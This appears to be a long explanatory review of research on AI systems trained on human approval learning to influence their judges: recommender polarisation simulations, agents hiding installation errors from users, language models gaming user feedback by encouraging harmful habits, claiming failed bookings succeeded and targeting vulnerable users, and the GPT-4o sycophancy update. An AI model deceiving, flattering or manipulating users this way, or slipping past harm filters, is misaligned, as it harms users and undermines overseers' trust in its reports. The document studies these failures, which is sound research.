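A defender of real-time reward can accept the result in Bob's case. If the scores are right, Bob has one bad step and then enjoys every later step far more than he otherwise would, so converting him is good for him. If that still seems wrong, the scores may be wrong because natural Bob understated how bad conversion is.

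Carroll and colleagues point out that this defence requires two assumptions that philosophers dispute. The first is that the value of a period of life is the sum of the values of its moments. James Griffin criticised this "totting-up" model of well-being, and other philosophers think the storyline of a life matters in its own right. A career that goes from failure to success may be better than one that goes the other way, even if their moments add up to the same value. Carroll and colleagues nevertheless accept the first assumption in their analysis.

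The second assumption is that scores from different selves are on the same scale. In Ivan's case, the app's behavior depends on this assumption. If we subtract 20 from both of his generous scores, they become 5 and 0, the same as in his ordinary mood. This changes none of his preferences, but it removes the app's only incentive to play music.

We can't work out this constant from Ivan's choices, because they depend only on the gap between the two options' scores, which is 5 in both moods. We could ask Ivan to rate each moment, but a high rating might mean that he feels better or just that he is being generous.

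Letting natural Bob correct his scores doesn't help much either, because it allows strategic scoring, which was also a problem for Pettigrew's average. Over three steps, he can prevent his conversion by changing his −100 to −171, and over thirty steps he would have to lower it below −2,600. Influenced Bob can undo the change to −171 just by raising his +100 to +101.

The defender can insist on sincere scores, whatever they imply. That is a fair reply to the objection about strategic scoring, but someone still has to find out which scores are sincere. The problem of scale is harder to answer because it remains even when everyone is sincere.

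### Recommender systems trained on engagement

A recommender system trained by reinforcement learning on engagement roughly maximises real-time reward. The reward for each recommendation is typically a click, a like or time spent, and it comes from the user in their current cognitive state. The match is loose because users can click on something without judging it to be good. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2024 that most deployed recommenders still chose items for immediate engagement, although interest in reinforcement learning was growing.

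Clicks give the company a common unit for comparing a user's selves at different moments, because a click brings in the same reward whether the user is calm or angry. But the comparison reflects what is good for the company, which may have little to do with what is good for the user.

Two early simulations tested whether ordinary training methods would find and use opportunities to change people. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulated a feed that recommends a sequence of 30 political posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each simulated user had a hidden probability of clicking on posts from each source. The "strong left" user, for example, started with a probability of 0.4 for left-wing posts and 0.1 for each of the others. Seeing a post from the opposing side made users more likely to click on their own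 side's posts afterwards, up to a probability of 0.75. The system had access only to the record of clicks and was trained with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation.

With left-wing users, the trained system spent roughly the first quarter of the run learning their preferences. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on. In the second half it mostly recommended left-wing posts to these users, who were now more partisan. It followed the same pattern with right-wing users, but with the political sides swapped. Its recommendations couldn't polarise the centrist user, so it recommended posts that matched that user's tastes. The same three phases appeared with partisan users who were not included in training.

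The logic is the same as in Bob's case. Suppose eight right-wing posts are enough to bring the strong-left user to the limit. Thirty left-wing posts without any polarisation would give 30 × 0.4 = 12 expected clicks. Eight right-wing posts followed by 22 left-wing ones would give

8 × 0.1 + 22 × 0.75 = 17.3.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude alternative that recommended posts at random for ten steps and then used only the source that had done best. It got about as many clicks as the trained system, yet training runs kept converging on the polarising strategy. They take this to mean that safer policies with similar rewards exist. But about a third of the ten random posts would have come from the opposing side, so the alternative polarised people too, and the comparison doesn't show how well a feed that polarised nobody would do.

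*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a system trained for long-term engagement with a myopic one, which considers only the next step. It represented tastes as directions on a circle and started all users near 130 degrees. Users tended to drift towards tastes they expected the feed to satisfy. They also chose more predictably when their tastes were near 80 or 270 degrees, so a feed could get more engagement by shifting their tastes there.

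| Who scores the recommendations | Myopic system | Long-term system |
|---|---|---|
| Users with the tastes they have at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| Users with the tastes they started with | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| Users with the tastes they would have had under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The long-term system got 31% more engagement and drove users' tastes into one small region of the circle. Its recommendations were worth about nothing by the tastes users started with. The myopic system shifted users' tastes in the same direction, but less. Penalising departures from users' initial and natural tastes reduced the shift but also lowered engagement somewhat.

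The researchers repeated the training with a model of users fitted to records of past choices, which is closer to what a company could do. The results were similar, at 6.40 for engagement and −1.24 when scored by users' initial tastes. A system can therefore learn to shift people's preferences without direct access to those preferences or to the rules by which they change.

Both teams built the opportunity into their simulated users. Kasirzadeh and Evans added the polarising effect, and the 2022 team chose a set-up in which a system trained by reinforcement learning would act on its incentive. The results are good evidence that standard training produces systems that exploit such opportunities where they exist, but they don't show how often real users provide them.

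### Do deployed recommenders change what people want?

Kasirzadeh and Evans based the polarising effect they assumed partly on a field experiment by Christopher Bail and colleagues, in which bots showed people opposing political views for a month. According to *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026), Republican participants became substantially more conservative, while the change among Democrats wasn't statistically significant. The paper also cites an experiment in which exposure to opposing views made people less hostile to the other side, and describes the evidence as mixed.

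One possible reason comes from its own mathematical model, in which more contact with opposing views reduces divisions if people move towards the views they meet, and can deepen them if people recoil. The model isn't fitted to data, so it can't be used to tell which reaction is more common. But a recommender that learned by trial and error wouldn't need that information in advance, because it would only have to learn which posts lead to more clicks later.

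Experiments on large platforms have often found little effect on attitudes. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) covers two experiments on Facebook and Instagram, published in 2023. One showed people less content from politically like-minded sources, and the other showed them less reshared content. Neither reduced survey measures of polarisation.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ranking algorithms in a field experiment with 9,386 adult social media users, whom survey companies recruited between July and October 2024. The researchers combined records of what people saw and did with several rounds of surveys. Four of the algorithms aimed to reduce polarisation. The fifth added news, which had reduced polarisation in a similar earlier experiment. The paper is subtitled "Reducing Polarization on Social Media without Sacrificing Engagement". If a different ranking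 can make people less polarised, the choice of ranking affects their attitudes, whether or not its designers intended it to.

Small average effects can also hide large effects on a few people. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports a large experiment that broke the link between users' preferences and the posts they were shown. This change should affect some users much more than others. In a simulation of the design, people with average tastes see much the same posts as before, while those with extreme tastes see very different ones. People worry about the second group, but an average over all users would mostly reflect the first.

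None of these experiments directly tests the prediction about real-time reward, because they compare different feeds and the prediction is about what a system learns when its training covers a longer period. A test would need to give otherwise identical systems different horizons and measure how their users changed. Surveys of political attitudes would also miss many changes that affect a recommender's reward, such as a growing taste for short videos. The evidence gives reason to doubt that feeds easily transform people's politics, but it doesn't rule out that some systems have learned to make their users easier to please.

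### What users can do about it

Users can push back by refusing to engage. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) examines how far ahead users must look for this to be worthwhile. In the model, a deliberate "system 2" decides whether to open an item, an impulsive "system 1" decides how long to stay, and the platform tries to maximise the time users spend.

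Suppose Maya opens a video app to learn the guitar. A lesson is worth 10 to her and holds her attention for 15 minutes. A celebrity clip is worth 8 but holds her attention for 20 minutes because she finds it hard to stop. The app tries to infer from what she opens whether she is one of the many users who really prefer clips. If she opens every clip, the app gains nothing by showing her lessons. Lessons become the better choice for the app only if she opens fewer than three quarters (15/20) of the clips it offers.

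The hardest case for her is when so many users prefer clips that the app keeps showing them until she refuses one. She can refuse now, get nothing on this step and receive lessons from then on, or she can accept clips forever. If γ is her discount factor, these options are worth

refuse: 10γ + 10γ² + … = 10γ/(1 − γ)

accept: 8 + 8γ + 8γ² + … = 8/(1 − γ).

Refusing is better if γ is greater than 0.8. Shirali restates this as an effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which here must be longer than five steps. In general, it must exceed

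r(lesson) / (r(lesson) − r(clip)),

where r is what an item is worth to her. If clips were worth 9.5, she would have to look more than 20 steps ahead. A user who is less patient than this goes along with the app, and ends up serving its objective instead of her own.

A small button for showing disinterest makes this easier, even if pressing it takes some effort. Suppose that effort lowers Maya's utility by 0.5. She can press the button whenever a clip appears and still watch almost three quarters of the clips until the app has learned what she wants. This reduces the critical horizon from 5 steps to 2.25. If lessons held her attention for only 5 minutes, she would have to turn down more clips to teach the app what she wants, and the horizon would fall only to 4.25. The button therefore helps least when the tempting item holds people's attention much longer than the one they value.

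The model assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the platform knows how each type of user behaves. It also keeps a user's interests fixed throughout a session, so Maya still wants to learn the guitar after an hour of clips. Bob is in a worse position because he would have to refuse the conspiracy content before seeing any of it. After one viewing, he no longer wants to refuse.

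## What happens if the person's verdict at the end scores the whole trajectory?

A designer who distrusts moment-by-moment scores could wait until the run is over and ask for one verdict. Carroll and colleagues call this target *final reward*. It scores every step, including the earliest, by the cognitive state the person is in at the end:

U_FR(ξ) = R_θH(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θH(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … (H terms in all)

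Using the person's final verdict is appealing because people often judge better in hindsight, when they know more and have had time to work out what they want. A student may resent a demanding teacher all term but be grateful by the summer, and most of us would trust the later opinion.

Final reward improves on real-time reward in one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, where a feed can serve news or clickbait and clickbait leaves readers disillusioned. Real-time reward favours clickbait on the last step, because the disillusionment can't lower any later scores. Under final reward the feed serves news throughout, because serving clickbait would leave a disillusioned reader to score the whole run.

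When Bob scores the whole run at its end, the AI does best by influencing him even if the run has only one step. If the AI does nothing, Bob stays natural and gives the step +10. If it shows him conspiracy content, he becomes influenced and gives the step +100. Under real-time reward, influencing him was worthwhile only in runs of at least three steps. Over H steps, the best run that leaves Bob natural is worth 10H and the best that leaves him influenced is worth 100H, so influencing him is optimal at every horizon.

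Natural Bob can't prevent this by objecting more strongly. Lowering his −100 to minus a million would change neither total, because that score counts only in runs where he sees the content and is natural again at the end. His only relevant score is the +10 for being left alone, which is compared with influenced Bob's +100. As with real-time reward, that comparison assumes the two Bobs' scores are on the same scale.

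Under final reward, the AI's actions also influence how the person will score them, so the best policy gets the person to score generously. For example, Ivan always prefers silence to music, but he scores everything higher after hearing music. The best three-step run is therefore silence, silence, music. When the app plays music just before the verdict, Ivan's good mood raises the scores of all three steps, for a total of 25 + 25 + 20 = 70, compared with 15 for constant silence.

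Carroll and colleagues continue Alice's story with a more realistic example. Her assistant, trained to maximise her future satisfaction, learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits, so it ignores her original request and supports her unhealthy eating. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though the outcome might have horrified her at the start.

### How closely RLHF resembles final reward

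Carroll and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF is similar to final reward. In the version that Paul Christiano and colleagues published in 2017, people compared short clips of an AI's behaviour. If a clip covers a whole run, the viewer judges even the start of the run by the opinion they hold after watching the end.

The same can apply to a chatbot's answer if each token (a word or part of a word) counts as a step. An annotator's view of the question may shift as they read, and they judge the whole answer by the view they hold at the end. An answer can therefore win a comparison by meeting the annotator's standards or by changing them. Carroll and colleagues mention flattery, an authoritative manner and hiding information as ways for a model to win.

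This comparison assumes that annotators return to the same starting state before each answer, but someone who has just read a persuasive first answer may read the second differently. Carroll and colleagues admit that treating every token as a chance to change someone's preferences is a stretch.

The closest target also depends on what counts as a step.

| One step is | When the person gives feedback | Closest target |
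|---|---|---|
| A token | After reading the whole answer | Final reward |
| A reply | After reading that reply | Reward with a horizon of one step |
| A turn in a conversation | Once, when the conversation ends | Final reward |
| A turn in a conversation | After every reply | Real-time reward |

The first two rows describe the same training procedure. If the whole reply is one step, any change in the annotator happens within that step, as with Bob's first viewing. Carroll and colleagues leave open whether the reward then comes from the annotator's state before or after reading. In 2024, they presented the last two rows as hypothetical variants, not as common practice.

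Clean matches of this kind need further assumptions. The AI's information has to reveal the person's cognitive state, people in the same state have to change in the same ways, and training has to cover the states of the system's future users. Otherwise the reward model mixes the evaluations of different people in different states of mind. Carroll and colleagues doubt that this accidental mixture would correctly balance a person's selves, and they expect that optimising it would still create incentives to influence people.

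Annotators are also often not the people who will use the system. The system then has a direct incentive to influence the annotators, and users encounter whatever habits worked on those annotators.

### What a comparison of two clips measures

The mapping to final reward treats an annotator's verdict as the sum of scores for the steps they saw. But people may also judge a clip by what they expect to happen next. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) illustrates this with a robot that should reach some treasure quickly.

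Suppose the treasure lies five steps to the right and gives a reward of 10, and each step gives a reward of −1. In clip A the robot moves one step left, to the edge of the grid. In clip B it moves two steps right. The *partial return* is the sum of the rewards for the steps shown, which is −1 for A and −2 for B. A scores higher, even though the robot moved away from the treasure.

Marklund and Van Roy propose that people choose by the *bootstrapped return*, which is the reward in the clip plus the viewer's estimate of the future reward from its last state. After B, the treasure is three steps away, so the rest of the run should be worth 10 − 3 = 7. After A, it is six steps away, so the rest should be worth 4. But some viewers may believe the grid wraps around, so a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right beside the treasure. For them, A ends one step from the treasure.

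| | Partial return | Bootstrapped return, ordinary grid | Bootstrapped return, viewer believes grid wraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A | −1 | −1 + 4 = 3 | −1 + 9 = 8 |
| Clip B | −2 | −2 + 7 = 5 | −2 + 7 = 5 |

The two viewers have the same goal but choose different clips. A third measure, the *cumulative advantage*, adds up how far each action falls short of the best one available. This measure also reflects the viewer's beliefs, but a system that interprets choices this way has to assume that those beliefs are correct. If the viewer wrongly thinks the grid wraps and the system knows that it doesn't, the system wrongly infers that the viewer wants something at the left edge.

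The bootstrapped model avoids this by learning two functions, a reward function r for goals and a value function V for expectations. Marklund and Van Roy's Alignment Theorem gives conditions under which this works. Some reward function must capture the person's preferences over complete futures, and the person must prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. In those imagined futures, the starting point must stop mattering in the long run. Under these conditions, some pair (r, V) reproduces all the person's choices between clips, and in any such pair, r captures their preferences over complete futures.

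RLHF commonly uses the partial return, although Christiano and colleagues' own experiments produced reward functions that reflected anticipated rewards. Using the partial return could teach an AI the wrong goal. Someone who only wants to win at chess will often prefer clips in which the AI captures the queen, and a model based on partial return may assign value to capturing queens for its own sake.

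The theorem separates what people want from what they expect, but it assumes what they want stays fixed. If one clip changes the viewer's goals, there may be no single r that fits their choices. The theorem also assumes the viewer sees everything that happens in each clip.

### A judge who sees only part of the trajectory

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models an AI that has full access to the state of the world and a person who sees only some observations. The person forms a belief about what happened and tends to prefer the run with the higher expected value under that belief. With unlimited comparisons, ordinary RLHF selects the policy whose runs look best to the person.

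In their main example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that requires them. The user sees only a log. The drivers are worth 1. CUDA is worth 10 if the installation succeeds and −5 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. The user dislikes this, so a hidden failure is worth −6.

If a log mentions only the drivers, either the agent stopped after installing them, for a total of 1, or it tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error, for a total of −5. A user who thinks these equally likely would value the run at −2. If the agent had logged the failure openly, the run would be worth 1 − 5 = −4, and the user would value it correctly. Hiding the failure therefore raises the user's estimate by two points while lowering the run's actual value by one.

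Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds half the time.

| Policy | True expected value | How it looks to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and log any error | ½ × 11 + ½ × (−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | ½ × 11 + ½ × (−5) = 3 | ½ × 11 + ½ × (−2) = 4.5 |

Logging errors is the best policy, but RLHF selects hiding them. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. A run's overestimation error is the amount by which it looks better than it is, or zero if it doesn't. A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to another if it has a higher average overestimation error and looks better overall. Here the average overestimation error is 1.5 for hiding errors and 0 for logging them. The definition doesn't require the agent to have intentions or beliefs, unlike the stricter definition of deception we applied to Nina's bookkeeping assistant.

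A more suspicious user would remove the incentive in this case. If the user were more than five-sixths sure that silence meant a hidden failure, logging errors would look best. But suspicion can also cause the opposite problem. Suppose the installation succeeds only one time in ten, and the user is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. The agent should stop after the drivers, which is worth 1 but looks worth −4.4 to the user. Trying CUDA and logging the result is worth −2.5 and also looks worth −2.5, so RLHF selects an agent that attempts an installation that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding anything.

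This is *overjustification*. A policy shows it relative to another if it has both a lower average underestimation error (how much worse runs look than they are) and a lower true value. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends an hour-long meeting proving how much work they did last week, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

Their main theorem states that these are the only two ways to go wrong. Take one policy that looks best but isn't, and another that is best but doesn't look it. Relative to the second, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is that

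how a policy looks = true value + average overestimation − average underestimation.

The first policy looks better although its true value is lower, so the person must overestimate it more or underestimate it less. The theorem assumes that the same state always produces the same observation.

If the user knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, their impressions would be right on average, but Lang and colleagues call that assumption unrealistic. They also tried a version of RLHF that takes the user's beliefs into account. In three of four small tests with a simulated user, it found the best policy where ordinary RLHF had not, though they attribute one of the three successes to luck. It failed in the fourth, where success and a hidden failure each had a 50% chance, as in the table above. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing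 errors, so no amount of feedback can show how much the user values each kind of success.

The user's reward function never changes in this model. But a DR-MDP counts beliefs as part of the cognitive state, so this is also a case of final reward, in which the final judge has a false belief about what happened.

### Waiting for the consequences, or simulating them

Users often discover later that beliefs of this kind are false. The user will learn that CUDA is missing when a program fails to start, so one remedy is to collect the verdict after that. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) develop this idea in *RLHS* for chatbots that give advice. They point out that feedback at the end of a conversation depends on how the person expects the advice to turn out, and the chatbot can influence that expectation. Training on such feedback therefore rewards the chatbot for making people too optimistic.

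Waiting for real consequences is slow, and exposing people to the results of bad advice raises ethical problems, so Liang and colleagues simulate the consequences. A real or simulated user talks to the chatbot and makes a decision. A language model then predicts the outcome, and the evaluator rates the conversation after seeing that prediction. The chatbot can still affect which product the user buys, but it can't make the purchase turn out better by misdescribing the product, because the prediction doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the user. This holds even if the predictions are somewhat inaccurate.

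How far ahead the simulation must look depends on the discount factor γ. If it stops after N steps, the estimated difference in value between two policies can be wrong by up to

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this is about 1.1 for 20 steps but less than 0.05 for 50.

In the main experiment, a chatbot advised shoppers who had a requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, but couldn't see the products' features. True utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that didn't meet the requirement. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $1,250 when $1,000 would have been enough scored 0.8.

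Language models stood in for the shoppers and judges during training. When these judges gave immediate feedback to a chatbot based on Llama-2-7B, its average rating rose to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. One chatbot trained this way falsely claimed that two products had 8K resolution. With simulated hindsight, the Llama-2 chatbot's rating was only 0.41, but its true utility was 0.18. When the much weaker Llama-2-7B predicted the outcomes, true utility was still 0.12.

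Liang and colleagues then tested chatbots based on Llama-3-8B with 200 people. Participants rated the service right after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could also return the product, which provided a measure of regret.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
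| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings are almost the same, so participants apparently couldn't tell at the time which chatbot was misleading them. This is strong evidence that late verdicts are better when someone has hidden facts from the judge. But the judge has to learn those facts before giving the late verdict. Participants who didn't buy anything got no further information, so their second rating couldn't reflect whether a chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase.

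Hindsight is much less useful if the AI has changed what the judge wants. In Liang and colleagues' model, each person's preferences stay fixed from the conversation to the last outcome, so a shopper who learns that her television lacks 8K resolution judges it by the requirement she had all along. But Bob judges by a standard that the AI gave him, so he is delighted to find his feed full of conspiracy content, whether we wait a month or show him a simulation of the month ahead.

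Delaying the verdict does help against changes that wear off. Nina may give her assistant five stars while its praise is fresh and two stars a week later. If Ivan gave his verdict after his generous mood had passed, his app would gain nothing from playing music on the last step, as long as it couldn't play more while he waited. Bob's new beliefs would also have faded if the AI had stopped showing him the content, but under final reward the AI has an incentive to keep showing it until he gives his verdict.

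Simulation, unlike waiting, would let a designer show natural Bob a prediction of his life as a conspiracy theorist and ask for his verdict before the AI had shown him anything. He would presumably reject that life, and the AI would leave him alone. But this would no longer be final reward, because the judge would be Bob as he was at the start.

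## Do language models trained on people's approval learn to manipulate them?

The chatbot that misled shoppers about televisions learned from judges who hadn't yet seen how the purchase turned out. Other researchers have trained language models on approval in a wider range of conversations, and AI companies have records of what their real users approve of.

Earlier studies had given some reason to expect manipulation. Ethan Perez and colleagues in 2022, and Mrinank Sharma and colleagues in 2023, found that language models are *sycophantic*, meaning they tend to confirm what a user already believes. RLHF seemed to contribute, though it wasn't clear how much of the tendency came from the text the models were trained on before RLHF.

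Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on user feedback teaches a model to manipulate and deceive users. Companies have good commercial reasons to train on this feedback, because a thumbs up costs nothing to collect and users keep coming back to a model that pleases them. But a model may have a lot of information about a user, which lets it adapt its tactics to that person, whereas it usually has none about the paid annotator who rates its answer.

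### Training on simulated thumbs

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, it talked to simulated users played by another language model, which also rated the replies from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as a thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs down. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization then trained the model to give more replies like those rated thumbs up and fewer like those rated thumbs down. The updated model went into the next round, and training continued until the ratings stopped rising.

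The score for a conversation was the average rating of its replies, and no conversation in the main experiments had more than two rated replies. The target was therefore real-time reward with a very short horizon.

| Setting | What the user brings | What raises the ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A strong wish to gamble, smoke, steal and so on | Encouragement | To encourage the habit, sometimes with practical tips |
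| Booking | A request for a ticket, room or table, which fails because of an error the user can't see | Not hearing about the error | To claim success, to cast doubt on the plan, or to carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Advice | Uncertainty about trying something harmful | Having tried it and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
| Politics | A question that reveals the user's opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

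Before training, the model almost always behaved well, except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. One simulated user was a pharmacist with a lottery addiction who was thinking of taking medicines from work to sell. A trained model called her plan clever and told her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice.

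The four settings differ in what they show. Claiming that a failed booking succeeded is plain deception. The advice setting is closest to Bob's case, because the model's first reply changes what the user does, which raises the user's later ratings. In therapy talk, the user already wants approval at the start, and the model only has to supply it.

Williams and colleagues call all of this *feedback gaming*. They think the model is more naturally described as exploiting flaws in how users give feedback than as changing what users value, although the mathematics allows either description. Their experiments are therefore better evidence that models learn to exploit weaknesses in the people who rate them than that training changes those people's values.

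### Learning whom to target

In the first experiments, every simulated user was exploitable. That is plausible for booking, where nobody can see the error, but not for therapy conversations, where many people would value an uncomfortable truth. The researchers therefore divided the therapy users into a vulnerable group, who rewarded encouragement, and a larger group, who rewarded sound advice. The model saw a short profile of each user, like the notes a chatbot may keep between sessions. The profiles implied that vulnerable users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent.

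Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while treating everyone else properly. An example with invented ratings shows why such a small group is enough.

| | Vulnerable user's rating | Other user's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sound advice | 5 | 8 |
| Encouragement | 9 | 2 |

Giving everyone sound advice earns an average of 0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 8 = 7.94. Encouraging everyone earns only 2.14. Encouraging the vulnerable users and advising the rest earns

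0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 8 = 8.02.

This would be the best available policy even if only one user in a million were vulnerable. It raises average satisfaction so little that nobody looking at the overall figure would notice anything odd.

When the model can't be sure who is vulnerable, it has to weigh a gain of 4 points if the user is vulnerable against a loss of 6 otherwise. With these ratings, encouragement raises the expected rating only if the user is more than 60% likely to be vulnerable. Williams and colleagues tested a version in which half the users were vulnerable and both groups opened with identical messages, so the model had to infer from the conversation who was vulnerable. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

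The model can also learn to pick out vulnerable users by an arbitrary clue. In another version of the experiment, the vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to exploit the users who liked red. It learned this faster than it had learned to exploit users with gullible profiles, perhaps because safety training makes a model more careful with people who seem gullible.

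### Why safety data and filters partly failed

The researchers tried to reduce the harmful behaviour by mixing standard safety examples into every round of training. This had little effect, even when the examples made up three quarters of the data.

It did improve the model's scores on public tests, which is worse than having no effect. One sycophancy test measures how much the model's accuracy on quiz questions changes when the user suggests a wrong answer. Another asks for comments on a poem, an argument or a piece of maths, and checks whether the model is kinder when the user claims to have written it. The tests didn't include the kind of user the model had learned to exploit. Training on exploitable feedback often had no effect on these scores, and when only 2% of the therapy users were vulnerable, the scores matched those of the original model.

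For the other remedy, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to filter out harmful conversations before they could count as good examples. They tried versions with a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point scale of harm, and also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly the best and none was reliable.

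In therapy talk and politics, the filter removed most of the seriously harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour by generalising from borderline conversations that the filter let through. In booking, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed this even though its instructions explained that users couldn't see the error and that hiding it was deceptive.

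A filter like this in effect adds a penalty to the target for whatever the judge flags as manipulation. Training then favours the best-rated behaviour that the judge doesn't flag, and in the booking case that behaviour was also harder for a user to detect.

Williams and colleagues also let a trained model write out private reasoning before replying, though it had not done so during training. The reasoning almost never led the model to drop a harmful reply. It nearly always presented the reply as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had written, and it often proposed deceiving users for their own benefit. This looks like evidence of intent, but written reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to why a model replies as it does, and the researchers draw no firm conclusion.

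### How far the result generalises

The experiments used artificial users, and some of the details are unrealistic. Booking tools don't fail every time, and most people who try something harmful don't reward the chatbot that suggested it. The main model, Llama, was also very small by today's standards, with 8 billion parameters. Harmful behaviour rose in the same way in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion, so the result is probably not specific to Llama. However, the largest systems are much bigger than any of the models tested.

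Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, not to estimate how often it does, and that a small minority of exploitable users is enough for it to emerge. Simulated users may also have a role outside laboratory experiments. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) describe a growing body of work that finds promise in using them to optimise language models.

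In a study with real people at about the same time, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that RLHF can teach models to mislead human evaluators about the answers to factual and coding questions. Williams and colleagues consider this a conservative estimate of what training on users would do, since the model had no information about the individual evaluators. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) cites both studies as part of a growing literature on how training can make models manipulative or dishonest. It also mentions newer remedies, including rewards designed to reduce deception.

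*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a less alarming result from training models to earn "Love Reactions" from users. Messages that earned this reaction had often ended with an affectionate goodbye, and the model began to overuse phrases like "bye, sending love!" The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with moderate optimisation and to 2.8% with aggressive optimisation. Only the aggressively optimised model repeated the word in an obviously odd way. The training also rewarded helpfulness and safety, and largely preserved both.

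This is also feedback gaming, but it is silly rather than dangerous. The difference may come from the other rewards, or from how hard the developers optimised for the reaction, since adjusting the weights was enough to limit the problem. The developers may also have missed harmful advice to a few users, which is much harder to count than extra goodbyes.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April to reduce the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

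OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training combines several reward signals, which measure such things as whether an answer is correct, safe and in line with OpenAI's published principles. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

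A small calculation illustrates how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives 8 to a frank answer and 6 to a flattering one, while the thumbs signal gives them 5 and 9. If thumbs make up a share w of the total reward, the answers score

frank: 8(1 − w) + 5w = 8 − 3w

flattering: 6(1 − w) + 9w = 6 + 3w.

The frank answer scores higher overall as long as w is below one third. Above that, the flattering answer scores higher overall, even though the frank answer still leads on the primary signal by the same margin.

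OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but a small number of users in a trial seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI decided to release it. It later called that the wrong decision. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, so they have the same weakness as the reward signal. If users approve of flattery during training, they will probably approve of it during the trial too.

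The episode fits what Williams and colleagues had predicted six months earlier, but it isn't a clean test because OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI described its account as an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback and planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

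### Approval and regret in conversations with Claude

That plan assumes that people's later verdicts differ from their immediate ones. The best evidence on this comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025.

The researchers studied what they call *disempowerment*. An interaction disempowers someone to the extent that it makes their beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less true to their own values, or their actions less consistent with those values. A transcript rarely shows a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for each kind of distortion. For example, Claude might confirm a user's delusion, judge whether the user is a good person, or write all of the user's messages in a romantic relationship.

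A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as most coding help. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's rating.

| Potential for | Example of a severe case | Frequency of severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms that a government plot against the user is real | 1 in 1,300 |
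| Distorted value judgements | The user relies on Claude for moral verdicts | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

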